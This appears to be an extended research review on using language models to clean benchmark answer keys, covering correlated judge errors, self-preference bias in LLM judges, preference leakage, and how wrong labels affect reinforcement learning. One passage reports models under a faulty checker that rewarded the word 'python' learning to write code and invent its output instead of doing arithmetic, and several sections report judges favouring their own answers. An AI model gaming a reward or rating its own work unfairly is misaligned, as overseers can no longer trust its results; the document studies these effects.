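A model can also repeat an error from a genuine source. The European Union sometimes publishes a law with a mistake and later issues a corrigendum, a notice that gives the correct text. The original stays online unchanged. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, checked a public dataset of EU law used in training. Of the 2,082 corrected passages whose version Gracia could determine, 95.5% appeared in the dataset in their uncorrected form.

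In a preregistered test, Gracia also asked five models 59 questions whose answers differ between the two versions, without giving them any documents. Of the 295 answers, 127 committed to one version, and 57 of those (45%) gave the erroneous one. The uncertainty range is 31% to 60%, so the models may have been choosing between the versions more or less at random. On three questions, all five models gave the erroneous version. One of these concerns plastics that touch food. The law as first published made a laboratory test optional, and the corrected law makes it mandatory.

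The study has several weaknesses. The AI model Claude both wrote the questions and judged the answers, and a law student checked only a few examples. Gracia co-founded a company that sells related tools. He expected a model trained on legal text to prefer the erroneous passages more often than its base model did, but it didn't. The study therefore does not show that the models learned these errors from the datasets he examined.

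The food-plastics question shows how such an error survives cleaning. Suppose the answer key, written from the law as first published, says the test is optional. A blind solver would probably say the same, so its answer would not be flagged. An auditor that reads the key would find nothing odd, because the question is unambiguous and the stored answer agrees with an official document. A vote among the five models would probably not catch the error either.

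A correct key can also be changed to a wrong one. If the key lists the test as mandatory, all five models' answers will differ from it, and a maintainer looking for unanimous disagreement will flag it. A careful reviewer might then check the originally published version of the law and replace the right answer with the wrong one. Only checking the corrigendum, or a consolidated text that includes it, would prevent this.

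### How many independent votes a panel is worth

Survey statisticians have a formula for how much information is lost when observations are correlated, and several studies now apply it to panels of models. Suppose that n models have the same error rate and that every pair has the same error correlation r. If σ² is the variance of one model's errors, the variance of the panel's average error is (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r). A panel of m independent models would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of voters:

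m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For twelve models with r = 0.5, this is 12 / (1 + 11 × 0.5) = 12/6.5, or about 1.8. Adding more models barely helps, because the result can't exceed 1/r, which is 2 here.

| Panel | Models | r | Effective voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six leading models and five small open ones (same study) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
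| Nine models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 judge configurations | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The nine-model panel comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which asked the models whether one sentence follows from another and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. The last row is from *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling in online shops. Its panel was more accurate than any of its individual judges, so a panel with few effective voters can still be useful.

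Real panels only approximate the formula's assumptions. Error rates differ between models, and *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the formula gives the variance of the raw average only if the models' error variances are equal. Correlations also differ, ranging from 0.16 to 0.60 in Kohli's panel, but a second method that doesn't require equal correlations gave almost the same result, 2.16 instead of 2.18.

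The formula also describes the variance of an average, not the accuracy of a vote. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) connects the two with a normal approximation, which predicts that a vote of twelve models, each 90% accurate with r = 0.5, will be right about 96.5% of the time. But the accuracy and r would also be the same if all twelve models failed together on 5.3% of the items and each erred independently on 5% of the rest. The vote would then be right only 94.7% of the time. If the joint failures always produced the same wrong answer, about 9% of the unanimous answers would be wrong.

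Errors in the ground truth can also distort r. If 4% of the labels in a two-option test are wrong, two unrelated models that each match 92% of the labels will appear to have an r of about 0.43. The three leading models in the table matched 91–93% of their labels, so wrong labels could account for some of their r of 0.56. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of label errors by reversing up to 10% of the labels at random, and r rose only from 0.21 to 0.23. But they used a panel of weaker models, whose many real mistakes would hide the effect.

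### What reduces the overlap

Adding a model from another family usually helps a little. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation between models' errors (r) was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families, which gives a panel of twelve 1.8 and 2.5 effective voters respectively. In Kohli's panel, r was about 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them, and the three most similar pairs were all from different families. Hossain and colleagues found no benefit among leading models, where r was 0.42 between developers and 0.40 among three Gemini models.

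Weaker models' mistakes overlap less with those of leading models. The average r between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07 in the same study, which is why the eleven-model panel has the most effective voters in the table. But the panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone, because the weaker models made many more mistakes. If a maintainer used weaker models to flag items, most of the extra items flagged would probably have correct keys.

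Changing how the models answer has had mixed results. Moving the options to different letters takes little effort and exposes mistakes caused by a preference for one letter. But asking the models to reason step by step made them more alike in Kohli's test, raising r from 0.39 to 0.46.

Search tools could supply a ruling or resolution that the models lack, but none of these studies measured how search changes r. Manrique and colleagues excluded web access, and Gracia's models answered from memory. Models that search may also make the same mistake because they find the same source, rather than because they remember the same text. In a large collection of French and Italian web pages, Gracia found copies of at least 124 passages of EU law that still contained the corrected error. For 113 of these passages, the copy he confirmed was outside the EU's own websites. A model that searched for the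 passage might find one of these copies and take it as confirmation that the wrong text is right.

Source documents help most when they show which version applies. Gracia gave the same five models both versions of each passage and asked which was correct. Without labels, they chose the corrected version 53% of the time, and naming the law made no difference. The four larger models mostly picked whichever passage came second. When each passage had its date and a label identifying it as the original or the corrigendum, these four chose the corrected version 99–100% of the time, while Mistral 7B, the smallest, chose it 65% of the time.

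The labelled test is easy because the prompt almost reveals the answer. In practice, someone has to find a correction before a model can use it. A program could do this in some fields. The EU's legal database links each law to its corrected text, the editors of internet standards publish their corrections in machine-readable form, and Crossref, a registry of scholarly papers, lists retractions. A maintainer could check the source of every stored answer against such records, including those that no model's output contradicts.

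## Whether models favour their own answers and those of related models

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada et al., 2026) describes a photograph of wood that Gemini 2.5 Pro captioned as beehives, adding a beekeeper who was not there. Twelve models then scored the caption. Most gave it a lower score than they usually give, but Gemini gave it the maximum.

Gemini may have shown self-preference, which means rating a text higher than its quality warrants because the text is the model's own. A simpler explanation is a correlated error, like the wrong answers about EU law that five models had in common. A model that mistakes wood for beehives when it writes a caption will probably make the same mistake when it checks one, and would then approve the caption whoever wrote it. As well as its own text, a judge (a model that rates or compares answers) can favour text from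 a related model, such as one from the same developer or a smaller one trained on the judge's output.

If a cleaning model favours its own prose, a maintainer can hide the prose and compare only the final answers. Errors that the cleaning model shares with related models need a different remedy, because hiding the prose doesn't remove them. In the made-up benchmark of 1,000 questions, the related model gained points even though the cleaning model didn't favour anyone's writing.

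### Recognising one's own summaries

Early evidence for self-preference comes from news summaries. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise articles from two collections that also included human-written summaries. Each model then chose the better of two summaries, one its own and one from another source. In a separate test, it had to identify its own. Llama 2 reversed 89% of its preferences when the order of the summaries changed, and GPT-4 reversed 25%, so the team presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

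GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. All three models tested favoured their own summaries. When two of them judged the same pairs, their rates of preferring their own summaries added up to more than 100%, so they can't both have been right.

Panickssery and colleagues then tested whether recognition causes the preference. After training on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 recognised their own summaries more than 90% of the time, and the better a trained version recognised its summaries, the more it preferred them. The team accepts that this correlation does not prove that recognition causes the preference. In another test, each summary carried a label naming its author, sometimes falsely. On one of the two collections, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 preferred the summary labelled with their own name, even when the label was false. On the other collection, and for Llama 2, swapping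 the labels made no clear difference.

### Separating preference from quality

A model that writes the better answer 80% of the time should choose its own answer 80% of the time, so a high rate of choosing itself does not show bias. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, therefore subtract an outside estimate of quality:

bias = share of pairs where the judge picks its own answer − share where the gold judges pick that answer

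The gold judges are three other models that vote on each pair of answers. In one comparison, they preferred Qwen2.5-72B's answers to Llama-3.1-70B's in 54.5% of pairs. Qwen preferred its own answers in 52.3%, and Llama preferred Qwen's in 50.0%. Qwen therefore underrated its own answers by the gold judges' standard, although it would seem slightly biased towards them if compared only with Llama.

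The bias that remained after this subtraction varied widely. It was 41.7 percentage points for the smallest version of Qwen2.5, which has half a billion parameters, and 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter version. It was 25.6 points for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 0.2 points for the version trained to follow instructions.

The small models may simply be bad judges. A judge that picks at random chooses its own answer half the time. If the gold judges prefer that answer in only 8% of pairs, the random judge gets a bias score of 42 points without any preference for itself. The smallest Qwen model was compared with Llama-3.1-70B, which is 140 times its size, so this could explain its whole score. The gold standard is also imprecise. On a sample of 100 pairs, the gold judges and human annotators agreed on 74. The overall win rates they gave were close, at 66% and 63%, but such a standard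 cannot establish a bias of two or three points.

Tasks with checkable answers don't need gold judges. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) measures how often a judge picks its own wrong answer over another model's right one. On one set of tasks, Llama-3.3-70B did this 82% of the time on average, far above the 50% expected by chance. But a judge that got a question wrong will tend to find the wrong answer convincing no matter who wrote it.

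Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. Where a judge's own answer was the worse of a pair, they replaced it with another model's worse answer to the same question and asked the judge again. Only the difference counts as self-preference:

excess = P(judge picks its own worse answer) − P(judge picks another model's worse answer)

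The better answer stays the same in both comparisons. The team reproduced four earlier studies and applied the control to 37,448 comparisons. Only 10.4% of the apparent bias exceeded the control, and about half of the individual results remained statistically significant.

| Judge | Task | Picked its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49% | −18 points |
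| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 33% | −5 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Open-ended instructions | 39% | 7 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MMLU | 54% | 3 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62% | 19 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU | 65% | 23 points |

The first row revisits one of the 2024 experiments. GPT-4 was less likely to choose the worse of two summaries when it had written that summary itself than when another model had. This result relies on one model, GPT-5, to judge which summaries were worse, but it casts doubt on the original finding.

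On MMLU, the larger models kept a substantial excess. Wrong answer keys could explain some of it, as with the overlap between strong models' mistakes, because a judge has good reason to prefer a right answer that the key marks wrong over another model's real mistake. Llama-3.3-70B's figure also comes from only 58 questions. However, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the control with only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and got consistent, though less precise, results. These replacements differ from the judge's own responses only in their text, so part of the excess probably does come from how the models write.

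Judges can also be biased against their own answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared answers that two outside models had scored within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale. They measured how often a judge chose its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted the baseline rate at which it chose a given answer in both orders when neither was its own. Of 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of other models and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answers 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time against a baseline of 42%.

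The pairs were less equal than this suggests, since the two outside models differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer. The baseline also can't remove a general preference that suits the judge's own style. A judge that favours long answers and writes long answers will often choose its own, even if it would rate another model's long answer just as highly.

### Medical answers and literacy questions

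Two studies of 2026 models seem to disagree about whether self-preference is still a problem. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising US doctors. The models came in pairs from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question from best to worst, without knowing who had written them. The main measure compares rankings of the same answer:

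rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

All eight judges ranked their own model's answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The bias was smaller in 200 simulated consultations, between 0.53 and 0.62 places. Across all its tests, the study covers 13,760 judgments.

Two other measures gave a different result. One compares the points judges awarded, and the other counts how many competing answers a judge ranked below its own.

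| Judge | Places higher than other judges | Points higher (0–5 scale) | Competing answers ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 0.73 | 0.64 | 30.2% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

Opus 5 almost always ranked its own answers first, but the other judges also ranked them best overall. GPT-5.6 Sol gave its own answers an average rank of about 1.7, whereas the other seven judges gave them about 4.7. Terra gave its own answers fewer points than other judges did, yet ranked them more than two places higher. This can happen if Terra marks all answers strictly. Points alone would wrongly suggest that Terra underrates its own answers.

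Much of the bias seems to extend to related models. Judges ranked their own family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, so it does not isolate the effect on the sibling model. Combining it with the main result, however, gives a rough estimate. Suppose a model ranks its own answer a places higher than the other families do, and its sibling's answer b places higher. The family result is the average of a and b, so a + b = 2.54. The main result compares each judge with seven others, one of which is the sibling, so a − b/7 = 1.22. Solving these gives about 1.4 for a and 1.2 for b. A model therefore favoured its sibling's answers nearly as much as its own, so replacing a judge with its sibling would remove little of the bias.

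Hiding who wrote each answer does little to reduce the bias. In a test on 200 questions, the bias was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown. It was about the same, at 1.26, when the marking criteria were removed.

The study doesn't show how much of the effect comes from a preference for familiar writing rather than agreement about treatment. A model that rates one drug as the best treatment will recommend it and give a high rank to any answer that does the same. Agreement from the other judges wouldn't show that the choice is right, because they are also models. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so there was no clinical standard to compare the ranks with yet.

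*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) found no meaningful self-preference. It tests what models know about English and Kiswahili at the level of early reading lessons. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash marked the short answers against a list of accepted ones, under instructions to allow differences only in capital letters, hyphens and spaces. To check for bias, the team measured how often only one of the three judges marked an answer correct, and whether this happened more often when the answer came from a model made by that judge's own developer.

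The difference in tasks probably explains most of the conflict. The medical judges had to rank eight long answers without ties. Five of the eight models had average ranks between 3.37 and 4.62, so a slight preference could easily move an answer by a place or more. The literacy judges only had to decide whether a short answer matched a list. They were unanimous on 97.0% of the Kiswahili answers and 92.1% of the English ones, which left few cases where a preference could show. Terra, which judged in both studies, was one of the most biased judges in the medical study but showed no meaningful bias in the literacy study.

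A strict rubric may not prevent self-preference by itself. Ansari and colleagues cite Pombal and others, who found self-preference even when judges applied objective yes-or-no criteria. A list of accepted answers leaves less room for judgement than most such criteria do. The medical study and the literacy study each compared their judges only with each other, so neither could detect a mistake that all its judges shared.

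### When a model supplies the reference

Reference answers did not prevent self-preference in the study of image captions, though the literacy result might suggest they would. Koyama and colleagues had twelve models caption 4,500 images and score all the captions, both with and without human-written captions for reference. They put the judges' scores on a common scale and measured how many standard deviations higher each model scored its own captions than the average judge did. All twelve models favoured their own captions in both settings.

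With references, measured bias rose for Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 1.84 to 2.64) and Molmo (from 0.86 to 2.62), but fell for GPT-4o (from 1.08 to 0.55) and Qwen2.5-VL (from 1.12 to 0.49). These changes are hard to interpret because bias is measured in a unit that depends on how much the judges disagree. If references make the other judges agree more, a model's measured bias can rise even if it scores its own captions no higher. One outlying judge can also distort the result. Without LLaVA-1.5, which gave Qwen's captions very low scores, Qwen's figure with references would be 0.93 instead of 0.49.

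The models also favoured captions from related models. Four models built on Qwen scored one another's captions above average in nine of twelve cases. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two of its successors, one of which reused some of its components and training data. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different developers, also favoured each other, so knowing who developed each model isn't enough to tell which models are related.

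A human caption is only one of many good descriptions of an image, so the judge still has a lot to decide. A short answer key leaves the judge less to decide, but a model that writes the key decides which wordings count as correct. *Knowing Without Naming* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can name a word from its definition. Qwen2.5-72B had written the lists of acceptable answers, so the team had Llama-3.1-70B write new lists for 299 of the English items and re-marked the same responses.

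Qwen's and Llama's lists of acceptable answers were identical for 61% of the items, and for another 28% Llama's list contained all of Qwen's answers and more. A model failed an item if it gave no acceptable answer in 21 attempts. Switching from Qwen's list to Llama's changed 5.4–7.4% of the pass/fail labels, depending on the model. Llama's list accepted a model's most common answer on 9–28% of the items that model had failed under Qwen's list, and the Llama models gained the most. In Chinese, where the right answer was often less clear, only 29% of the lists were identical and 17–26% of the labels changed.

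This is fairly direct evidence that a model-written key can favour models from the same family as the one that wrote it, because only the key changed and the responses stayed the same. The longer lists would help every model, but they helped models related to Llama most. Some of those gains may be deserved, since Llama may have added correct synonyms that Qwen had missed. Only a human review of the added answers could show how many of the gains were deserved.

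Xia and colleagues also argue that Qwen's original key did not favour Qwen, because Qwen models failed more items than Llama models of similar size. In the smaller pair, Qwen failed 29.4% of items and Llama failed 23.3%. This is weak evidence, because Qwen may be worse at the task, and a favourable key could have narrowed the gap without closing it.

A model that writes the questions as well as the answers can gain further advantages. Its questions may cover facts it tends to get right, and if it gets one wrong, the key will contain the same mistake. In the literacy benchmark, drafting the questions from curriculum documents and having experts review them reduced these risks. The experts rejected 15 of 150 Kiswahili questions and 3 of 140 English ones. In the second Kiswahili review, most of the edits added valid answers that the drafting step had missed. When such answers are missing, any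 model that words its answers differently from the one that wrote the key loses points.

The benchmark's check for self-preference covered only the marking, so it doesn't show whether the model that drafted the questions, or related models, had an advantage in answering them. To measure that, several models could each write a test from the same documents, and every model could then take every test. If models did better on their own tests than their results on the others would predict, the tests would favour the models that wrote them.

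### Models trained on a relative's answers

A judge can also favour a model from another developer if that model learned from the judge's output. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave 30,000 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B and used each model's answers to train separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B. They started from versions without instruction training, so that the copies would not already have learned from another model's answers. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then judged pairs of the trained copies by their answers to open-ended questions.

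The preference leakage score compares how often a student wins when its own teacher is the judge with its average win rate under both teachers:

score = (win rate under its own teacher − average win rate) / average win rate

For example, a student that wins 60% of comparisons judged by its own teacher and 40% of those judged by the other teacher scores 20%. The team averaged this score over the two students in each pair.

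| Teachers | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

If two students are equally good on average, a score of 27.9% means that each wins about 64% of the time when its own teacher is the judge and 36% when the other teacher is. A developer could therefore reverse the ranking by changing the judge. But the score is close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, even though those students also had different teachers. The most likely explanation is that these two models write and judge in similar ways and Gemini differs from both.

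The effect grew with the share of training data that came from the teacher. It was also stronger when the teacher and judge were more closely related, when the student was smaller, and when the questions were subjective. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mainly pick up surface features such as format. The judges had difficulty recognising their students' text, which fits the medical study's finding that a judge can favour an answer without identifying its source.

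### What carries over to short answer keys

If a cleaning model solves each question blind and a program compares the letters or numbers, the model has no prose to favour. The new MedCalc-Bench labels came from a process like this. Models from the same family could still gain an advantage if they share the cleaning model's errors or its choice between two versions of a formula. But the large effects in the medical rankings and the preference leakage experiments should not carry over directly, because those judges compared long answers and the effects were largest where judgement was most subjective.

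The risk returns whenever a model reads an argument for an answer. A model choosing between an old reference solution and a new one may favour the one that resembles its own writing, even if the key will store only a number. The closest evidence is the MMLU results from Roytburg and colleagues. The final answers were single letters, but the judges compared written responses, and the two largest models in the table chose the worse response about 20 percentage points more often when it was their own than when it was another model's. Using a model to write lists of acceptable answers carries a similar risk, as the Llama key showed.

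None of these experiments measured the whole cleaning process. Li and colleagues trained student models on a judge's answers but compared them only on open-ended questions, so it is unclear whether such students also gain from a short answer key that the judge has corrected. Xia and colleagues changed the key but did not have experts decide which of the new answers were right. In a fuller test, two model families would separately clean the same answer key, and experts would review each proposed change without knowing which family made it. Models from both families would then be scored on both cleaned versions. If each family did relatively better on the key cleaned by its own member, the expert review would not have removed the bias.

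## What happens when cleaned answers become training targets

Ye and colleagues relabelled the MedCalc-Bench test set and about half of the training set, then trained a model on the new training answers. An error in a training label can change how the model answers questions that nobody relabelled.

### From stored answer to reward

Developers commonly train models to reason with a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A checker gives each of the model's attempts a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the reward label and 0 if not. The training program then compares each attempt with the others on the same question:

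advantage = reward − average reward of the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. Some versions also divide the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the label for a question is wrong. Of eight attempts, four give the true answer, two give the label's wrong answer and two give something else. The average reward is 0.25, so the two attempts that repeat the label's mistake have an advantage of 0.75 and the four correct ones have an advantage of −0.25. Training therefore pushes the model away from the right answer. But if none of the eight attempts gives the label's wrong answer, every reward and advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the question. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) calls a wrong label active if the model can produce it itself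 and inactive if it can't.

A strong cleaning model's mistakes are probably more likely than a careless human's to reinforce wrong answers during training. A human's copying error can put an answer in the key that no model would reach by reasoning, but a strong model's mistake is usually plausible, and other models often make it too. A cleaned training set could therefore have fewer wrong labels than the original, but each one could do more damage.

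Training can work surprisingly well with inactive errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, describes an experiment that used the model's own most common answer as the label. At the start of training, only 37% of the labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were, because most wrong attempts did not match the wrong label and so were still marked wrong.

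### Errors that cancel and errors that a model can learn

Some checking errors are random. Let f₊ be the chance that the checker rewards a wrong attempt and f₋ the chance that it rejects a right one. Right attempts then earn 1 − f₋ on average and wrong ones earn f₊, so the difference between them is

J = 1 − f₊ − f₋

If 20% of right attempts are marked wrong and 20% of wrong attempts are marked right, right attempts get an average reward of 0.8, wrong ones get 0.2, and J, the difference, is 0.6. The model still learns in the right direction, but more slowly. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), learning stops when J reaches 0, and the model gets worse when J is negative.

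Random errors partly cancel because a question that gets a false reward in one round will probably get a correct one in the next. A wrong label doesn't change between rounds, so it pushes the model in the same direction each time. Wrong labels on different questions can still offset one another if they have nothing in common, because the model has no general rule to learn from them.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied errors that follow a rule. They trained small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, and deliberately added faults to an otherwise perfect checker. When the checker rejected right answers in a certain format, the models stopped using that format and eventually did about as well as with the perfect checker. When it accepted near misses, after about 50 training steps almost every attempt earned a reward, and the models stopped improving.

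The worst results came from rewarding any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under the perfect checker. When it was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, because the model began writing code and inventing its output instead of doing the arithmetic. The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes.

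These faults applied to every question, and a single wrong label applies to only one, but a cleaning model's mistake can affect a whole group of questions. If the model misreads the rule for one medical calculator, it will mislabel many patients in the same way, and a model trained on those labels can learn the misreading and apply it to new patients. For example, if the labels were always calculated by multiplying high methadone doses by 12, the trained model would learn to use the older conversion. This would probably cause a lasting error on one calculator rather than a general collapse, and an average over all 55 calculators could easily hide it.

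### How many wrong labels training tolerates

Published estimates of the tolerable error rate conflict. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B, an open model from Alibaba, on 374 programming problems. Each time a problem came up, they decided at random, with a fixed probability, whether to reverse the test results for the whole group of attempts. With 20% of groups reversed, the model's score on other problems stayed within one point of its score after training with no reversals, though the uncertainty range includes a loss of almost three points. With 30% reversed, the score fell by about two points.

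Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion using fixed wrong labels. They started with Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to a set of mathematics problems, all of which the original key had marked wrong. Earlier researchers had trained the same model on these answers, and it scored within 5% of a model trained on clean labels. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the answers and found that eight were right. They then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem and a second model check for matches. Removing the matches cut the set by 16.4%. After training on the remaining answers, the model scored 9.0% lower on MATH-500, a standard mathematics test, than after training on clean labels.

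This use of a cleaning model is unusual because the researchers wanted a set with no right answers. If GPT-5 Pro wrongly listed an answer as valid, they lost an example but did not contaminate the set. However, the removed answers may not fully explain the earlier result. In Zhu and Kang's tests, average accuracy fell by 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels and by 9.8 points with 100%, or a little under one point for each additional ten percentage points of wrong labels. At that rate, 16.4% right answers would raise accuracy by only about 1.5 points, less than half the difference between the two studies.

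| Error in the training signal | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of groups reversed at random (Plesner and colleagues) | Qwen3 8B | Within 1 point of clean training |
| 30% of groups reversed at random (same study) | Qwen3 8B | 2 points lower |
| Rewards reversed on 40% of questions (a study in Gupta and Joshi) | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% instead of 75.9% |
| Rewards reversed on 30% of questions (same study) | Llama-3.1-8B | Collapse |
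| 10% wrong labels from the model's own mistakes (Zhu and Kang) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1.5 points lower |
| 100% wrong labels from the model's own mistakes (same study) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.8 points lower |
| A reward for any answer containing "python" (Egashira and colleagues) | Small open models | 0.6% instead of 85.6% |

Gupta and Joshi resolve most of the conflict by distinguishing types of error. Plesner and colleagues redrew their errors at random and state that they did not model a checker's persistent blind spots. Zhu and Kang's wrong labels stayed the same and matched mistakes the model already tended to make. During training, their model earned 149% more reward on the wrong labels than on clean ones, because it only had to repeat those mistakes. A cleaning model's errors also stay the same and are often plausible to other models, so Zhu and Kang's figures are the better guide to their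 effects.

By that guide, training on a set with 10% wrong labels would lower average accuracy by a point or two. This is less than the word "destructive" in the title suggests, but accuracy on a single attempt can understate the damage. With several attempts at each problem, the model trained on entirely wrong labels solved fewer problems than it had before training.

The evidence also comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. The training data for one of these models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, probably included some of the test problems. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Training with random rewards raised its accuracy on this test by 21.4 points, almost as much as training with correct ones. Its apparent tolerance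 of bad labels may therefore not carry over to other models.

Developers can't rely on the training reward to reveal the problem either. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced some right answers with the wrong answer that the model being trained gave most often. On one set of mathematics problems, a Llama model's reward rose almost equally fast no matter how many labels were wrong, because the model fit the wrong answers about as easily as the right ones.

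### One model, two sets of labels

The MedCalc-Bench experiment tests labels that a stronger model actually wrote. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B on the same 4,593 patient notes and questions. One copy received rewards for matching the original labels and the other for matching Gemini's new ones. Everything else was the same, including the order of the questions, and each copy made eight attempts at each question. The reward was

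reward = 0.1 × (answer is readable) + 0.9 × (answer matches the label)

where each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if not. Before training, the model matched the physicians' answers on 28% of the 50 test items they had worked out.

| Test | New labels | Original labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 items, graded by physicians' answers | 51.9% | 38.4% | 13.5 points |
| 887 items, graded by the new labels | 71.4% | 62.6% | 8.7 points |
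| Three related tests, combined | – | – | 0.9 points |

The 887-item result is partly circular because Gemini wrote both the training labels and the test answers. If Gemini always scored patients on the day of admission, or always used a particular version of a formula, the copy trained on its labels could learn to do the same and gain points for it. The other copy would lose points wherever it had learned a different but equally defensible choice. Grading both copies by the original labels as well would show how much of the difference depends on who wrote the answers.

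The physicians' answers are a more independent standard because the physicians had seen neither label. An answer that followed Gemini's habits counted as correct only if the physician had made the same choice. Some circularity may remain, because the physicians and Gemini could consult the same calculator website. The team picked these 50 items from cases where the two labels differed most, so the larger gain on them is not an estimate of the average benefit.

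The published uncertainty range for the 13.5-point gain, 10.6 to 16.6, looks too narrow. It reflects how accuracy varied between saved versions of the model late in a single training run, not the uncertainty from testing on only 50 patients. The gain amounts to about seven items. If exactly one copy was right on 13 items, and it was the new-label copy on ten of them, an ordinary 95% range for the difference would run from about 0 to 28 points. The gain is more believable because the new labels also did better under every combination of training settings the team tried on the 887 items.

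Much of the gain could come from learning when not to answer. The original labels never include "unknown", so the first copy earned no answer reward for declining, whereas 5.7% of the new training labels are "unknown". Of the 887 test items, 66 have "unknown" as their answer, and getting all of them right would be worth 7.4 points, most of the 8.7-point difference. The physicians gave no number on up to 16 of their 50 items, more than enough to account for the whole gain there. Separate results for items with and without a computable score would show whether the new labels improved the model's ability to decline, to compute scores correctly, or both.

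The related tests suggest a small improvement beyond the original task. On MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam, the copy trained on the new labels scored 0.2 or 1.0 points higher, depending on how randomly the models chose their words. On MedCalc-Bench Verified, it scored 1.4 or 1.9 points higher. That benchmark's creators didn't use Gemini's new labels to make their own, so this may be the best available estimate of the gain in calculation, although some of the benchmark's labels are also wrong.

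The copy trained on the original labels also outperformed them, reaching 38.4% when the labels themselves matched the physicians on only 20% of the 50 items. Most of its training items had better labels than these 50, and it evidently did not learn all the errors in the rest. Training can therefore reduce the effect of bad labels, at least when the model already has some knowledge of the task.

For comparison, Zhu and Kang tested labels corrected by people. They took 600 training items from BIRD, a set of questions that a model must turn into database queries, and corrected 372 by hand, with one researcher proposing each correction and another checking it. On a test corrected by another organisation, five models much larger than Qwen3-8B scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher after training on the corrected items than after training on the originals. This is stronger evidence that accurate labels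 help, but BIRD had unusually large room for improvement because 62% of the labels were wrong to begin with.

### Removing doubtful answers or rewriting them

A developer who suspects a stored answer is wrong can drop the question or replace the answer. Mistral, a French AI company, dropped doubtful mathematics problems in *Magistral* (2025). It started with about 700,000 problems, had an existing model try each one 16 times, and removed those the model never solved or solved too easily. It trained a new model on the rest and repeated the test with that model. It then removed problems where most of the new model's attempts agreed on an answer that differed from the stored one.

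The second model was stronger at mathematics, so it was less likely to discard problems just because they were hard. But it had already trained on the problems it was checking. If it had learned a wrong label in the first stage, it would agree with that label, and the mislabeled problem would not be discarded.

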